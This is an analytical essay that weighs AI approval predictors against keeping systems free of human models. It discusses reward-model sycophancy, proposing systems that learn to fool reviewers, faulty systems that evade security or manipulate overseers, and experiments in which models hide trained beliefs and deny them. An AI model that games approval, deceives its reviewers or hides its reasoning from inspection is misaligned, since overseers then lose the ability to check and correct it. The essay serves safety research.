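# Predicting Human Approval While Keeping AI Systems Free of Human Models

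## The conflict between predicting approval and withholding human models

Two AI safety proposals conflict on how much capable AI systems should know about people. One is to train a model to predict whether people would approve of a described action, and to use its predictions to screen what other AI systems propose. The other is to build AI systems that know as little as possible about human psychology, since that knowledge also makes it easier to manipulate and deceive people.

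Both proposals date from 2019. K. Eric Drexler argued for approval prediction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long technical report on where AI was heading, which he wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for withholding knowledge of people in a much shorter post, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar was a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. MIRI summarised their claim in its *February 2019 Newsletter*.

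### Advanced AI as a collection of services

Drexler starts from how developers already build and use AI, whereas much earlier writing on advanced AI imagined a single agent, more capable than any person, that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to pursue them better. In his account, research and development produces systems that perform tasks, usually within a fixed budget of time and computing power. He calls a task performed for a client a service. The client may be a person who wants a letter translated, or another program that needs the objects in a camera image identified. Large services use smaller ones, much as an engineering firm gives the stress calculations to one specialist and the costing to another.

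AI services could also include AI development, which consists of human tasks such as choosing an architecture, preparing training data and testing the result. If AI can take over human tasks piece by piece, it can take over these too, and AI technology then speeds up its own improvement without any one program having to modify itself. Drexler expects this to lead towards what he calls comprehensive AI services, a pool of systems that can supply a new service for almost any request. Some would interpret what the client wants and ask for clarification, while others would build, test, monitor and upgrade a system to do it. People would get what they hoped for from a general-purpose machine without anyone needing to build the single self-improving agent that worried earlier writers.

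Drexler's standard example is language translation. A translator does better work if it understands some chemistry, history and human motives. But as Drexler pointed out in a talk that preceded his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), the system still only turns one string of characters into another. He concludes that a system can have very wide knowledge and a narrow job. He means this to apply to knowledge of people too, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

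Part of the report's account of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) has aged badly. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on a broad body of data and then adapt to many uses. The critic got the impression that the report envisioned a separate model for each task, trained from scratch. Today a translation service and a programming service may well run on the same underlying model, which learned from an enormous quantity of text that people wrote, much of it about other people. A service that performs a narrow task can therefore run on a model that has learned a great deal about people.

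### Why people cannot review everything

A pipeline of this kind produces more than people can read. Drexler deals with the problem by separating three kinds of human involvement. Participation means that a person carries out a step of the work, so the work has to wait for them. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching what the systems do and stepping in when something looks wrong. He argues that basic research on algorithms can run fast with only guidance and monitoring because its products do not act on the world directly. He expects extensive human involvement in applications, which do. He still treats human attention as scarce, and thinks models of human concerns could help direct it where it is needed.

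Programming tools now offer some evidence on how scarce it is. Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, used to ask the user's permission at each risky step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are harmless. So Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests.

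The paid testers were working on other people's code and had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own, so the 13.6% may understate what an attentive owner would catch. Anthropic also had a product change to defend. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if repeated requests reduce attention. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people do better with fewer, larger questions.

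Anthropic has since handed most of these decisions to the automated check, which became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check as a substitute for a human approver, but the check's task is narrower than the one Drexler has in mind. It compares a command with a list of dangerous kinds of action and with what the user has asked for, whereas a general predictor of approval would have to estimate how people would judge a plan that none of them has seen.

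### A transit network and its judges

Kumar and Garrabrant explain their worry with an example in which developers want to use their very capable AI system to design the mass transit network for a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that the system is safe. They first run it in isolation on data about an invented city, then about stranger ones, to see whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence. The developers now have to decide whether that is enough to run the system on the real city and build what it recommends.

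In the original example, people judge the designs themselves. To add Drexler's component, suppose that an AI system, the *proposing system*, produces thousands of candidate networks, each with a route map, a timetable, a budget and a written case, and that the city's planning office has twelve people. An *approval screener* sits between the proposing system and the planning office. It is a service built around a model that predicts whether people would approve of a proposal, and it passes each design, rejects it or refers it to a person.

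*Approval* is a person's favourable judgement of a proposal, given the information and time they have. A council member who reads a ten-page summary on the train and votes for a proposed bus network has approved it. *Actual preferences* are what people would want on reflection, and approval tracks them imperfectly. The same council member would have voted against the network after working out that its last bus leaves the hospital before the night shift ends. Kumar and Garrabrant build their argument on this gap. They define success as satisfying actual preferences, and treat approval as one of several stand-ins for those preferences.

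A *human model* is any learned representation, explicit or implicit, that lets an AI system predict what people think, want, judge or do. If a proposing system has learned from past planning disputes that residents forgive a slow bus more readily than a cancelled one, it contains a human model, even though no engineer put one there. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include an accurate forecast of how many people will ride the number 9 tram, which seems harmless and which any competent transit planner needs. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to specify the task of designing a transit network without modelling people at all, because the network is for people to use. In practice, withholding human models is therefore a matter of degree.

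Two of the harms at issue are manipulation and deception. *Manipulation* is influencing people's judgements or choices by exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. A proposing system manipulates the planning office if it puts a ruinously expensive tunnel in the last appendix because tired reviewers skip appendices, even if every statement in the document is true. *Deception* is causing people to hold false beliefs because doing so serves the system's objective, as when the system reports an inflated passenger forecast because designs with high forecasts win approval. A forecast that is merely wrong is an error that better data would correct, but more data about the planning office could make a deceptive system worse.

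### Two views of a predictor of approval

Drexler wants broad predictors of human approval to serve as safety components throughout the collection of services. They would learn from the vast record of people's opinions about one another's actions and supply the common sense that explicit instructions leave out. For example, a client who asks for a cheap transit network does not think to add that it must not run through a cemetery, but a predictor of disapproval could reject such a design before anyone had to look at it. The predictor could also flag doubtful points for human overseers. Drexler suggests consulting a person when a prediction indicates that people would care about something but not whether they would approve, so the screener has a third verdict besides pass and reject.

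Drexler does not claim that this works everywhere. He writes that the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, with a city's transit network somewhere in between. He also said in the 2018 talk that people will build predictors of human desires anyway, if only to "sell you products or brainwash you in politics". He sees this as a reason to plan for using the predictors in safety work. A reader who already distrusts human models could fairly take the same remark as evidence against them.

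Kumar and Garrabrant urge researchers to work more on AI systems that perform well without human models, alongside the existing work that relies on them. Their example of a human model is a highly accurate machine-learning model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, which is very nearly the component Drexler recommends. They argue mainly that a design's appeal is weaker evidence of its quality when the system that produced it has learned what looks good to people, and that a system able to model people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. They say they do not intend their arguments to be decisive, and they spend a good part of the post on why human models are hard to do without.

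Both sides use urban transport as an example. Drexler expects broad knowledge to be valuable and "in itself" unthreatening across a range of tasks that extends to engineering urban transport. He thinks a system's safety depends chiefly on its task and the objective that shaped it, and he sees enormous risk if a company applies the same understanding of people to the pursuit of unconstrained profit. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the knowledge itself also matters. If two systems produced equally attractive transport networks, they would more readily trust the one that had not learned to model people.

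They write that to the extent that modelling people is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and to the extent that it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. They say researchers should choose between these options early in designing any approach to safe AI.

In a collection of services, the choice of whether to include human models might be made separately for each service. In the transit case, the approval screener could hold a rich human model while the proposing system worked from street plans, vehicle specifications and costs, with as little information about people as the task permits. Both sides offer some support for this idea. Drexler observes that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it communicates with the others. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that keeping a system independent of information about people would strengthen human checks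 and reduce the damage that bugs can do.

Neither point settles whether one service can hold the knowledge of people while the others go without it, or whether that would make the whole arrangement safe. The proposing system might learn about people despite the precautions, from passenger numbers or from which designs the screener rejects. Even if the separation were complete, a system with no understanding of people could submit thousands of designs and hit on some that score well with the screener but serve the city poorly.

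## What an approval predictor has to know about people

How much an approval screener can catch depends on what its predictor has learned about people. Drexler's proposed predictor takes as input a description of an action or event, such as a plan to close the riverside road for four years to dig a tunnel. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the idea of learning approval from what people have written, and his own list of sources includes news, court records, moral philosophy, advice columns, sitcoms and CCTV footage.

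Such records contain little information about things nobody has tried yet. Drexler therefore suggests a crowd-sourced contest in which participants try to "fool the AI" with difficult cases, and developers train the predictor on the cases it gets wrong. A participant might describe a tram service that is always punctual because the trams skip the stops in poor districts.

The idea of acting on predicted approval is older. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect a human overseer to rate most highly. In *Abstract approval-direction* he defines the quantity to maximise as how good the overseer would consider an action "upon reflection", and compares this with giving an agent a goal to pursue in the world. Drexler moves the prediction into a component that other systems can consult. He thinks a general model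 of approval could also help an approval-directed agent by supplying a sensible first guess in situations unlike any the overseer has rated. But Drexler's sources mix quick reactions, such as tweets, with considered judgements, such as courts' written opinions, which are closer to what Christiano had in mind.

Drexler suggests several uses for the predictor in engineering design. Predicted approval can supply defaults, so that a tram stop has a shelter even if the client forgot to ask for one. Predicted disapproval can act as a constraint, as it did for the route through the cemetery. The predictor can also help decide when to consult a person, because Drexler expects even a model that predicts approval unreliably to be better at predicting what concerns people. It might predict with confidence that residents care about a row of old trees, but not whether they would give up the trees for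 a faster line.

Predictions used as constraints need to be more accurate than those used as defaults, because a client can see and remove a default they dislike, but nobody sees a good design that a mistaken constraint has ruled out.

### Approval of an event and the event itself

Drexler points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is a different task from predicting whether the event will happen. A simple way to combine the two is to average over the possible outcomes of a plan:

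average approval = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given the plan) × P(approval given the outcome)

Suppose 80% of residents would approve of a tunnel that opens on time and 10% would approve of one that opens years late. If the chance of opening on time is 70%, average approval is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. If the engineers wrongly put that chance at 95%, the figure rises to about 77%, although the approval model is the same and is right about the residents. (People may not judge a gamble by averaging its outcomes, so this is a simplification.)

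Drexler accepts that a predictor of approval will miss consequences that nobody foresaw, but he expects it to be effective against misguided or perverse plans whose intended consequences people would reject. In the case of the last bus that leaves the hospital before the night shift ends, the predictor can estimate how people would feel about stranded nurses only after another service has compared the timetable with the shift pattern. Without that comparison, the predictor would make the same mistake as the council member who read only the summary.

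The division of labour also affects which components need knowledge of people. A service that forecasts flooding in the tunnel needs knowledge of geology but not of people. A service that forecasts passenger numbers still needs a human model, even when a separate component handles approval.

### Training from comparisons

Drexler leaves the training method open. The nearest thing in wide use today is the reward model, which gives a numerical score to an AI system's output and which developers use when they train language models. In the usual method, judges see two outputs, A and B, and choose one. The reward model assigns each output a score r, and training adjusts the scores to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula

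P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

Suppose two reports on a proposed tram line are equally good, but one has a more confident tone. If 73% of judges prefer the confident one, the predictor fits their choices by scoring it ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point, higher. That point is purely a bonus for confidence.

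If the cautious report contains better analysis, worth half a point to the judges, the confident report still leads by half a point. The predictor then predicts that 62% of judges will choose the confident report, although it is the worse one. This prediction is correct if the judges behave as they did before. If an engineer deleted the confidence bonus, the predictor would instead predict that 62% will choose the cautious report. That prediction would be closer to the judges' actual preferences but wrong about their approval. An accurate predictor of approval therefore has to learn judges' errors as well as their preferences.

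In practice, it is hard to tell whether approval reflects an answer's quality or the judge's bias, since confident writers may often be right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats length, agreement with the user and expressed confidence as correlated cues that each carry some information about quality. It cites experiments that weakened the link between an answer's length and its score. The altered models predicted people's preferences less accurately overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where judges favoured the longer answer. The judges' choices alone don't show whether they failed to notice padding or the questions needed long answers.

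Scores learned from comparisons show which of two bus networks people would prefer, but not whether they would accept either, because adding ten points to every score changes none of the predicted probabilities. To pass or reject a network, the screener also needs yes-or-no judgements, or comparisons with a fixed alternative such as keeping the present buses.

### What current predictors have picked up

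The best-studied error is a preference for answers that agree with the user, or sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a reward model will learn this preference. They pair answers that endorse a user's mistake with answers that correct it. For each pair, they convert the rate at which people prefer the endorsing answer into log-odds, as in the confidence example, and then average the results. If people's choices fit the formula, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive.

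The reward can favour correction even when judges prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they favour the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs and reject it by 99 to 1 in a tenth, the average log-odds of preferring agreement is slightly negative.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on a substantial share of the questions, roughly 30–40%. A learned human weakness may not always be the cause, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer could also score the wrong one higher.

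Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges may reward agreement with a user because they share the user's belief, or because they like supportive answers even when they don't share it. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. A council member who rates replies to her own questions about the tunnel would be in that position.

Predictors also make errors that people do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared human choices with those of four reward models, using responses altered to add a particular feature. The reward models favored agreeable responses about as strongly as people did, but favored jargon and vague statements considerably more. Language models used as judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they also favored agreement more than people did. A screener built on such a model might therefore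 pass a vague transit plan that the planning office would send back.

Some of what an approval predictor encodes comes from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that differences in values between Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models carried over into reward models trained on them, even when the experiments controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Choosing the judges carefully therefore gives developers only partial control over what the predictor encodes.

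Hiring more judges may not help much. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push judges' errors in the same direction, in which case the usual check, whether judges agree, will not reveal the problem. For example, twelve planners who all read the designs at the end of a long day may agree closely but make the same errors because they are all tired.

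Written principles, another possible remedy, have not reliably removed the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores responses on separate, readable criteria. Its training preferences came from a Gemma model that judged responses by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. Because the criteria were readable, the experimenters could see this and add a penalty, and the models they trained then changed their ratings of a text much less when the user claimed to like or dislike it. The correction worked because people had already decided that sycophancy was an error. Preference labels alone could not have shown this, since they record which response a judge chose but not why.

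### Wishes, errors and persuasion

A predictor's knowledge of people can include what they want, such as level boarding for passengers with prams. It can also include where their judgement fails, such as when tired reviewers skip appendices, and how messages change their minds, such as when a council member who opposes a proposed tunnel comes round after reading about one child's long walk to school. Knowledge of what people want makes the predictor useful for screening proposals. The other two kinds of knowledge are more obviously useful for manipulation, and the danger grows when a proposing system is optimised against the predictor.

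Training from comparisons does not separate a judge's wishes from her weaknesses, because a single score combines her wish for accuracy with her weakness for a confident tone. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) breaks a reward model's internal activity into many separate features and uses the language model GPT-4o to describe the texts that activate each one. One feature that tracked human preferences corresponded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, which looks like a wish. Another corresponded to structured, analytical content, which is harder to classify. People want sound analysis, but a document can look analytical without being sound.

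An approval predictor learns something about persuasion even if nobody intends it to. If a reward model scores whole texts, anyone can give it two wordings of the same proposal and use the difference in scores to estimate how many more judges the higher-scoring one would persuade. The comparisons used to train it don't show how a particular person changes her mind over a long conversation, since each records a single choice. But the underlying language model may have learned a good deal about that from its training text.

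How much of this knowledge a screener needs depends on what its developers ask it to predict. To predict the planning office's verdict on the actual document on a Friday afternoon, the screener needs all of it. Developers could instead present every design as a plain list of routes, costs and journey times, and ask the screener to predict the verdict on that list. The wording would then have little effect on the verdict, so the screener could do without most knowledge of persuasion.

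If developers want to predict judgement upon reflection, in Christiano's sense, the prediction should not include judges' errors. But the developers need examples of reflective judgement to train on. They could pay a few judges to spend a week on each design, which is slow and expensive. Or they could start from quick judgements and correct them for known errors, which again requires a model of the errors.

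Driving is the easy case, as Drexler suggests. A screener for a self-driving car can judge manoeuvres described by speed, distance and braking force. It has to account for the fact that passengers want to arrive and that nobody wants to be hit or badly frightened. People misjudge stopping distances, but engineers can calculate them instead of relying on anyone's approval. The screener needs no information about persuasion. The driving system still has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, so it contains a limited human model.

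Predicting approval of city plans requires knowing far more about people. Residents want different things, and Drexler notes that a broad model of approval has to represent both this diversity and people's attitudes to one another's preferences. A resident without children, for example, may still approve of paying for school buses. Current reward models are a poor basis for this. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared their scores with the survey opinions of different social groups and found that the models consistently favour the same groups. On one of its two datasets, the average correlation between the models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. Switching to another vendor's model would probably leave the same residents at a disadvantage.

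Knowledge of reviewers' errors can be used to protect them. In the city case, a screener that knows reviewers skip appendices could move the cost of the tunnel to the first page. Knowledge of persuasion is harder to justify, because a screener does not have to persuade anyone, though it may need some idea of what manipulation looks like to recognise it in a proposal. Stripping proposals down to plain facts would reduce that need, but it would also discard arguments the planning office might have wanted to read.

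### Whether partial preferences are enough

A screener might need much less knowledge if it only had to rule out serious harm. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019), Stuart Armstrong makes a similar claim that AI systems designed to have little impact on the world need only a simplified version of human preferences. He argues that no purely formal definition of low impact can work, because every action changes countless things irreversibly, including the convection currents in a room. A definition has to specify that breaking a vase matters and disturbing the air does not, which is information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant list impact measures as safety research that does not rely on human models, but if Armstrong is right, even impact measures need a small human model.

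Armstrong also argues that specifying such simplified preferences is strictly easier than specifying everything people value. People disagree widely about morality, but people of almost any political or cultural background would tell a cautious robot to leave the vases alone. Still, he expects specifying these preferences to be much harder than the rest of the work on low-impact systems, an intuition based on his own failed attempts. A commenter on the post replied that Armstrong was asking for protection against every conceivable set of values, however absurd. The commenter thought that a capable AI system would probably form concepts that exclude the absurd ones, and that informal reasoning could justify reasonable confidence in a good outcome.

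Armstrong also uses "partial preferences", a term from the post's original title, for something more specific. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, these are single judgements within a person's own picture of a situation, such as "this painting is better than that one". A brief hypothetical can elicit them, though some hypotheticals evoke conflicting preferences. In one of his examples, the question is whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, at a 10% risk that all of them die. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes each partial preference as a comparison tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. The data for reward models usually include the comparison but not the mental model. If a planner chose the confident tram report because she took confidence as a sign of careful work, she was expressing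 a preference for careful work, but the training data record only her choice.

Armstrong's claim seems broadly right for the screener's role as a constraint. Hardly anyone wants a tram line through a cemetery or nurses stranded at midnight, and a predictor could learn such objections from cases where people agree and their judgement is fairly reliable. It would need to know little about people's weaknesses and almost nothing about persuasion. It would still depend on other services to discover that the nurses would be stranded.

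The claim does not cover choosing among acceptable designs. Residents disagree about questions such as whether to spend a fixed budget on frequent suburban trains or on all-night buses. If the screener rejected a third of 3,000 designs for plain defects, the twelve people in the planning office would still have 2,000 to read. To shorten that list much further, the screener would have to predict which compromises people would accept, which requires the richer human model that simplified preferences were meant to avoid.

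## Why modelling people makes a system harder to check

The planning office approves a transit network because it looks good, and hopes that it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant object to human models mainly because such models make looking good weaker evidence of being good. The office needs an *independent audit*, a check on a system's output whose errors the system has not learned to predict or exploit. Human judgement becomes less able to provide that check as the system learns more about how people judge.

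### What a favourable review is worth

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of all designs are good and that 90% of the good ones look good to reviewers. If the proposing system knows nothing about reviewers, perhaps 10% of its bad designs look good by accident. Out of 1,000 designs, 450 good ones and 50 bad ones then pass review, so a design that passes is good with probability

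450 / (450 + 50) = 0.90.

Now suppose the system has learned what impresses reviewers, and 80% of its bad designs look good. The same 450 good designs pass, along with 400 bad ones, and the probability falls to

450 / (450 + 400) = 0.53.

The reviewers are as careful as before, and the designs are no worse on average. But a favourable review now adds almost nothing to what the office already knew, which was that half the designs are good.

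A human model might also improve the designs by helping the system serve passengers better. But for a favourable review to be as reliable as before, about 89% of the system's designs would already have to be good when the review began. The office would then be trusting the system and learning very little from its own review.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's mark is a fair measure of what she knows if she has studied the material. If she has studied past papers instead, the mark measures how well she takes exams, and the higher it is, the less closely it follows her knowledge.

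People do not want to be fooled, so a system that respected all their preferences would not fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if developers relied on a good human model in this way to solve the problem that human models create, they would depend heavily on the system having learned this particular preference and acting on it. If the system has not learned it, they expect it to fool reviewers to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

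The rise from 10% to 80% is an assumption, and knowledge of people would not cause it alone. The proposing system would also have to be rewarded for gaining approval. If developers trained it only on simulated journey times, knowing that reviewers skip appendices would not increase its reward. Drexler, who thinks safety depends chiefly on a system's task and objective, could accept the arithmetic and attribute the rise to the objective. Behavioural experiments are needed to find out how often real systems exploit what they know about people.

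### Selection by training and by debugging

Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. When developers reject a version with visible flaws, debug it and try again, they favour versions whose flaws they cannot see. Suppose the task is so hard that only 5% of versions produce good designs, while reviewers still catch 90% of the bad ones. If the developers keep going until a version passes, it is good with probability

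(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32,

although no system involved knows anything about people.

Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than in-loop optimisation, where the system or its training process searches for outputs that people will like. One reason is that outer-loop optimisation happens less often. A team might reject ten versions in a month, and ten yes-or-no verdicts carry at most ten bits of information about the reviewers. A training run can adjust a system many thousands of times, and if a model of the reviewers helps set the score, every adjustment can move the designs towards what reviewers like. Developers who reject a version can also investigate why it went wrong, which a training algorithm does not do.

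An approval screener could produce either kind of pressure. It works like a reviewer if it only judges finished designs, but it becomes part of training if developers use its verdicts to improve the proposing system.

### Bugs in a system that knows about people

Developers may also implement a sound theory of safe AI badly. Kumar and Garrabrant reason that a system's behaviour depends on what it knows, and that a bug changes this dependence in unintended ways. If the system knows a great deal about what people want, its faulty behaviour can depend on that knowledge too. They want the slightly wrong systems that developers might build instead of the intended one to be safe as well.

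Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign, which makes the system minimise what it should maximise. A system meant to solve puzzles would then solve them badly, while one meant to satisfy human preferences would produce whatever people want least.

Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the model with an incentive to write fluently. The human raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

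The accident shows that when a system has a learned model of people's preferences, a sign error can produce something worse than gibberish. But it did little harm, and the output was so offensive that nobody could miss it. A bug in a system without human models might be harder to notice, for example if it made the system underestimate the load on a tunnel roof. So it is far from obvious that bugs are worse on average in systems that model people. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, because those outcomes depend on information about people.

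A faulty system might also break through its developers' security, hide its activity or manipulate the people in charge. A good psychological model makes all of these easier because it helps the system predict what mistakes people might make and which loopholes they might overlook. A very small design change can turn modelling into manipulation. A tool that predicts how the planning office would react to each of fifty draft reports is useful for finding the unclear ones. It becomes manipulative if another component picks the draft with the best predicted reaction, whether or not that draft is accurate.

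Deliberate deception requires some modelling of people. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) draws on developmental psychology to explain that a deliberate deceiver's plan relies on another person holding a false belief, so the deceiver has to understand that others can hold false beliefs. Having this understanding doesn't imply an intent to deceive, since a teacher also needs it to correct a pupil's mistake.

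Kumar and Garrabrant mention three other risks. If a system accurately encodes what people value and acts to protect it, outsiders could threaten those values to extort something from the system. A model of people might share whatever makes people matter morally, so running it could cause suffering, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime. And because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them may come to contain parts that pursue their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to add only a little risk. The approval screener would still carry the last two risks even if the proposing system had no human model.

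### Garrabrant's revised argument

In a conversation published in 2021 with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant said the 2019 post had left out the strongest reason for avoiding human models. He still thought that a system modelling people might slip into manipulating them, but he now worried most that its overseers could not tell whether it was modelling people or manipulating them.

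He thought twenty years of serious effort might produce methods for telling whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that models people does so for a legitimate purpose or to manipulate them.

If he is right, a rule against modelling people at all is easier to enforce than a rule against manipulating them. If an inspector finds signs of reasoning about reviewers in the system that lays out tram routes, she can raise the alarm without working out what the reasoning was for. The same signs in the approval screener would not be evidence of a problem, because the screener is supposed to reason about reviewers.

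According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), influence is manipulative because of the process behind it. That process is hard to detect because honest and manipulative documents can rest on the same predictions about the reader. For example, a screener could use the prediction that reviewers skip appendices to move a tunnel's cost to the first page, while a proposing system could use it to hide the cost in an appendix.

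### Detecting that a system is modelling people

Researchers have since tested several methods an inspector might use. Most are *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict some property, such as the user's age or whether the model is lying.

Inspection would be easiest if reasoning about people had its own recognisable signature. It may have one in the human brain, where a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about outdated photographs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked for a similar signature in language models. In one of their stories, Alice looks away while an object moves, and the model has to work out where she thinks it is. In a matched story, a photograph shows the object's old location. A third version replaces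 the story with a short Python program that copies a list and then changes the original.

The researchers worked mainly with the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and its 1,920 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied the output of one head from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measured how far the answer shifted. Mostly the same heads tracked whether Alice's belief, the photograph or the copied Python list was out of date. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with the pattern for Python and at 0.76 with the one for photographs. A signal taken from the photograph stories changed the model's answers about Alice slightly more than one taken from the belief stories.

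An alarm attached to these heads would therefore go off when a system was merely copying a list. The overlap was partial, since the belief signal affected Python answers only about a third as much as Python's own signal did. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that models have other machinery specific to beliefs, which an inspector might still find.

In 2024 Chen and colleagues published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from inside the model Llama-2-Chat-13B, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same attributes with accuracies of 92% to 98% from the text of the conversations alone, using counts of words and letter sequences and no language model. The probes' success is therefore poor evidence that the model had formed a picture of its user. Garg's result does not show that the model lacked one,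 because AI models playing users with a given attribute had written the conversations, and the attribute was visible in the text.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found stronger evidence of such a picture. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation, covering 13 attributes such as education, income and hostile intent, and trained probes to predict the models' answers. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Probes trained on prompts in which users described themselves scored 0.98 or more on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7.

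These representations of the user affect what the models do. When Holmov and colleagues changed only Llama-3.1-8B's internal representation of the user's intent, from hostile to harmless, the model refused 62% of harmful requests, down from 98%.

An inspector could not rely on a system's behaviour to show that it has no human model. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that probes could detect a sender's unstated purpose inside six models, even though models often respond only to the literal message. Representations of other people's beliefs may also be hard to track. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these representations shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while the model's representation of what is true in a story stays fairly stable.

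These results make even Garrabrant's easier distinction look difficult. Enforcing his rule requires evidence that a system has no human model, and a probe finds only what its designers thought to look for. For example, the 13 attributes don't include a tendency to skip appendices. But all these studies used models trained on human text. A human model should be easier to notice in a system trained on little besides street plans and vehicle specifications, because any sign of one would be out of place.

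### Detecting manipulation in a system that models people

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing Garrabrant's harder distinction. The researchers gave models questions that they could answer correctly when asked neutrally. They counted a model's agreement with a user as sycophantic if the user claimed that 18 − 12 is 5, and as genuine if the user claimed that it is 6.

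In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, sycophantic and genuine agreement looked almost the same. In the middle layers, a simple measure of internal activity separated them with an AUROC above 0.97. AUROC is the probability that the measure ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vennemeyer and colleagues could also increase sycophantic agreement while hardly affecting genuine agreement.

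This counts against complete pessimism, because two replies that both repeat the user's claim differed inside the model. But the two labels differ only in whether the claim is true, so the measure may have detected the model recognising a false claim rather than trying to please anyone. A manipulative transit report could consist entirely of true statements, and this measure might not detect the manipulation.

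The difference also varies between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that sycophantic responses separated cleanly from other responses in both a Llama and a Gemma model. The direction that separated them accounted for 84.7% of the variation in internal activity in Llama but 0.1% in Gemma, where an inspector who looked only at the largest patterns would miss it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also found distinct internal patterns for sycophantic and factual agreement, and an intervention that reduced sycophantic agreement much more than factual agreement. But the intervention overlapped almost equally with both patterns, so the difference between them does not explain why it affected sycophantic agreement more.

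The first difficulty in lie detection is knowing when a model is lying, since a lie is usually defined as a statement the speaker believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

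Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to get round this in *Did you lie?* (2026) by training 13 models to hold a hidden belief or habit and deny it. They kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. Some of the models had learned to believe that the user was a woman. One of them used feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly. It was modelling the user and concealing that it did so, which makes it a closer match to Garrabrant's worry than a model that lies about geography.

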